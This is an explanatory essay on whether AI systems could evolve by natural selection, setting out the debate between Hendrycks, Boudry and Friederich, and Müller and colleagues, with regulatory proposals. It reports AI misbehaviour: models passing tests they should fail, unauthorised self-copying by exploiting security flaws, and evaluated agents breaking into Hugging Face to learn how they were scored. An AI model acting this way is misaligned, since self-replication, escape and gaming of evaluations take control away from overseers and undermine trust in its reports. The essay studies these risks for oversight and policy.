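The comparison with bacteria fits escaped AI systems better than it fits a model that passes a safety test it should have failed. Resistant bacteria multiply by themselves, whereas the model is copied only because a company runs more copies of it. The company's imperfect tests therefore select for passing tests, as Ofria's did with his digital organisms, and they select for escape only if escaped systems can keep copying themselves.

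### Domesticated animals and competitive markets

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Wild animals became selfish under blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection.

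Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, with small random changes. AI companies sometimes redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do. They also borrow from each other, so a useful trait can spread even if the lineage that first had it doesn't.

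Domestication in this sense means that people control reproduction. It does not imply safety, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Domestication also comes in degrees. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

Market competition does not have to make selection blind either. Flying became safer during decades of competition between airlines because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

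These examples show that competition can reward safety when customers notice accidents and companies pay for them. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a user may never learn that an assistant's answer was flattering and wrong, and some of the harm may fall on people who are not customers. Boudry and Friederich add that AI has so many uses that regulators may fail to foresee all the ways it can go wrong, and that engineers do not understand its inner workings as well as they understand a plane's. They argue, however, that poor understanding does not make selection blind. Farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, although potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous.

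Boudry and Friederich also doubt that deception would explain how AI systems became selfish, because a system that hides its selfishness to pass selection must already be selfish. Ofria's experiment weakens this objection, because programs that behaved differently in a test spread without first being selfish. But Boudry and Friederich add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria did notice what his programs were doing, and he eventually found a check that worked.

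### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry made a similar case against Müller and colleagues in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July 2026 commentary in PNAS. He agrees with them that the debate about AI risk pays too little attention to evolution, as he had written in Quillette. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, and tests may miss rare disasters.

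If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 uses. At ten million uses a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged their animals from the outside, without knowing any genetics. But a breeder's mistake first affects one litter, while a company can put the same fault into every copy of a model at once.

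Boudry also argues that real deception serves the deceiver's interests, and that a deployed language model has none, because its future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, because if users prefer a model that misleads them pleasantly, the company may run more copies of it and train the next model on users' ratings. The lineage that produces such answers can then grow, even though the model gains nothing within the conversation. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

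### What gets copied, and who decides

The two sides are partly describing different things, because a company copies a running model and develops its successor through different processes. Users and developers also copy the material they add to a model. Müller and colleagues (2026) treat some of this as genetic material, including adapters (small sets of extra weights) and merges (combinations of several models' weights).

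| What gets copied | Where differences come from | Who decides what spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A running model | Almost nowhere, because digital copying is nearly perfect | The company, which runs more copies when demand rises |
| Adapters, prompts, notes and tools | Users, developers and sometimes the agent itself | Whoever runs the system or passes the material on |
| The design of a successor model | Developers' changes to architecture, data and training | The developer, influenced by sales and test results |

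Deployed copies of one model barely differ, so they are a poor example of an evolving population. They are more like the cells of a body, which multiply without competing to found new lineages. Adapters, prompts and notes vary much more, and people can pass them from one system to another, so they come closest to evolving without a central breeder. Successor models also inherit a great deal, but developers can change any of it. In Lo and Zhao's terms, choosing among existing models is Darwinian, while passing learned improvements to the next model is Lamarckian.

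The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it applies to any changing population, separates the effects of selection from those of redesign. If $z$ is a trait of each copy and $w$ the number of successors it has, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is selection, which depends on whether copies with more of the trait have more successors. The second is the change in the trait between each copy and its successors, for example through retraining.

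Suppose 60 per cent of running copies belong to a careful model that follows a rule 99 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent to a careless one that follows it 90 per cent of the time, so the average is 95.4 per cent. The careless model is more popular, so its copies double while the number of careful copies stays the same. This lowers the average by about 1.5 percentage points. The developers then retrain both models, raising the careful one to 100 per cent and the careless one to 95. That adds about 3.3 points, so the average rises overall even though selection favoured the worse model.

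Boudry and Friederich's case is strongest where developers keep making such corrections, and Hendrycks's where developers cannot see the problem or lose customers by fixing it. The equation does not show who did the selecting. It gives the same result whether the careless model's copies doubled because users liked it or because it copied itself.

People still make most of these choices. Boudry and Friederich point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Self-modifying agents do produce their own variants, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine people chose the benchmark and the rule for selecting parents. Even if AI systems took over their own development, they might plan their successors, and selection would then not be blind. Hendrycks suggests that if several systems could edit their own values, those that valued spreading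 above everything else might displace the rest.

### Copying without evolution

An AI system would come closer to reproducing independently if it could copy itself without human help. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

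For self-copying AI systems to evolve by natural selection, their copies would need to obtain computing power and avoid deletion for long enough to copy themselves again. Their descendants would also need to inherit differences that affect how many further copies they make. A high success rate at self-copying in a laboratory is therefore evidence that AI systems have one of the necessary abilities, but not that a population is evolving outside the laboratory.

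*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes a biological case that met all these requirements. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have spread from one animal to another and become lineages that evolve on their own. The cells began as parts of a body that controlled their growth. Such cancers are rare, but they show that a lineage can escape from a system that once controlled its copying.

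The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, falls short of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

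METR's account shows how quickly behaviour can spread among agents running at the same time. It does not show that agents which joined the attack had more successors, or that any successors inherited what they had learned. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* called the agents' behaviour functional self-preservation and replication, but sharing discoveries with other agents is not reproduction. Such behaviour could become heritable if later agents started with the same messages and files, or if a developer trained a new model on that material without filtering out the attack.

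### Humans and AI as one individual

Evolution can also join separate organisms into one. Ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells of animals and plants, and their descendants now reproduce as a unit. Biologists call such events major transitions, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years. Rainey asks whether people and AI systems could become parts of a single individual in this way.

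Rainey describes three routes. In the first, AI systems do not reproduce, but they change the conditions in which people live so that selection acts on human groups. In a framework he developed with Hochberg in 2025, AI then works as a scaffold, an outside structure that organises selection. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description, because companies retrain and update them but they do not reproduce independently. In the second, AI lineages reproduce and form partnerships with people.

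On the third route, children inherit AI systems as part of their upbringing. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* suggests this could happen if parents copied the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. The combination of person and AI would then have something like parents and offspring.

Selection could act on such combinations only if families' AI systems differed in ways that affected how many children the families had, and if the children's systems kept those differences. Current products make this difficult because a company can update everyone's assistant at once, which removes most of the differences between families, and may replace a model many times within one human generation. Personal records would be more likely to last. The proposal therefore identifies a way joint evolution could begin, but people would first have to adopt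 new habits of inheritance.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) writes that a human and an AI system could share some properties of an evolutionary individual without forming a single mind, and asks what further organisation a single mind would require.

### Who may make copies

Müller and colleagues mainly propose that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. This may no longer be possible for models whose weights are public, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can make another. It is more practical for closed models, but it would give great power to whoever ran the central authority. Hendrycks warns that a powerful group or repressive government could build its own values into an advanced AI system. He also notes that variety makes a population less vulnerable to a shared fault. An authority that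 approved only a few models could reduce that protection.

Boudry supports a narrower measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on this even though they disagree about how close the danger is. Some agent systems already start temporary helpers for parts of a task, so the law would have to distinguish these from copies that outlast the task and can keep copying themselves.

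Müller and colleagues justify acting now with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that the principle tends to leave out the harm done by avoiding a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, left people breathing more pollution from fossil fuels. This objection is weaker against a ban on self-replicating agents, because an agent can do most useful work without deciding how many copies of itself to make. Boudry is also open to a special rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

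Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot easily enforce the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose checking each system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and can pass to later versions.
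- Something produces new variants, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, sales, survival or evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud service.

Under their proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry. They could not release agents that acquired cloud computing on their own or deployed themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a signature that let its developer revoke that variant.

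Simply counting these properties would probably flag too many systems, because a coding agent with a memory, a browser and several competing versions already has four of them. Regulators would also need to ask whether the properties form a loop that runs without people, in which the system's own changes affect how many copies it makes. Ancestry records can trace code and weights, but not every idea that one developer borrows from another, and people who release agents illegally are unlikely to keep such records.

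Rana and Singh also want independent logs of high-risk actions, and shutdown tests with terms that evaluators set in advance. Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to overlook a fault. But if the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the evaluators' test becomes another selection criterion. Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and by monitoring systems in ordinary use, as Ofria eventually did with his organisms.

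Hendrycks also proposes inspecting a system's internal workings. He warns that an honesty check can work as intended and still miss a dangerous plan, because the system might sincerely believe the plan is safe. Boudry expects people would need domesticated AI systems to hunt down any feral ones. This would help only if the domesticated systems were capable enough to succeed and stayed under control, which Müller and colleagues doubt.

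### Signs that survival is taking over

The clearest sign that survival was replacing designers' choices as the basis of selection would be AI copies that no person or company had started and that made further copies themselves. Even many such copies would not prove that the systems were evolving. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without evolving, because nothing introduces variation among the copies.

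Investigators would therefore have to follow the copies for several generations. They would look for inherited differences, perhaps in notes or tools, and check whether copies with some of these differences had more descendants. Comparing them with randomly chosen copies, like Bedau and Packard's neutral shadow, would help rule out luck. If copies recovered from failures without human help, that would be another warning sign, since the coevolution model suggests that self-reliance removes the advantage of serving people.

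A gradual change inside companies would be harder to recognise, because people would still be approving every copy. Regulators could compare the versions that developers rate most highly with those that stay in use. A company might decide to withdraw an agent because a newer one is safer, but keep it for years because too many customers depend on it. One such case might be ordinary inertia. Evidence of such a change would be stronger if, across many companies, how hard an agent was to remove predicted how long it stayed in use better than its test results did, and if its successors inherited whatever made it hard to remove.
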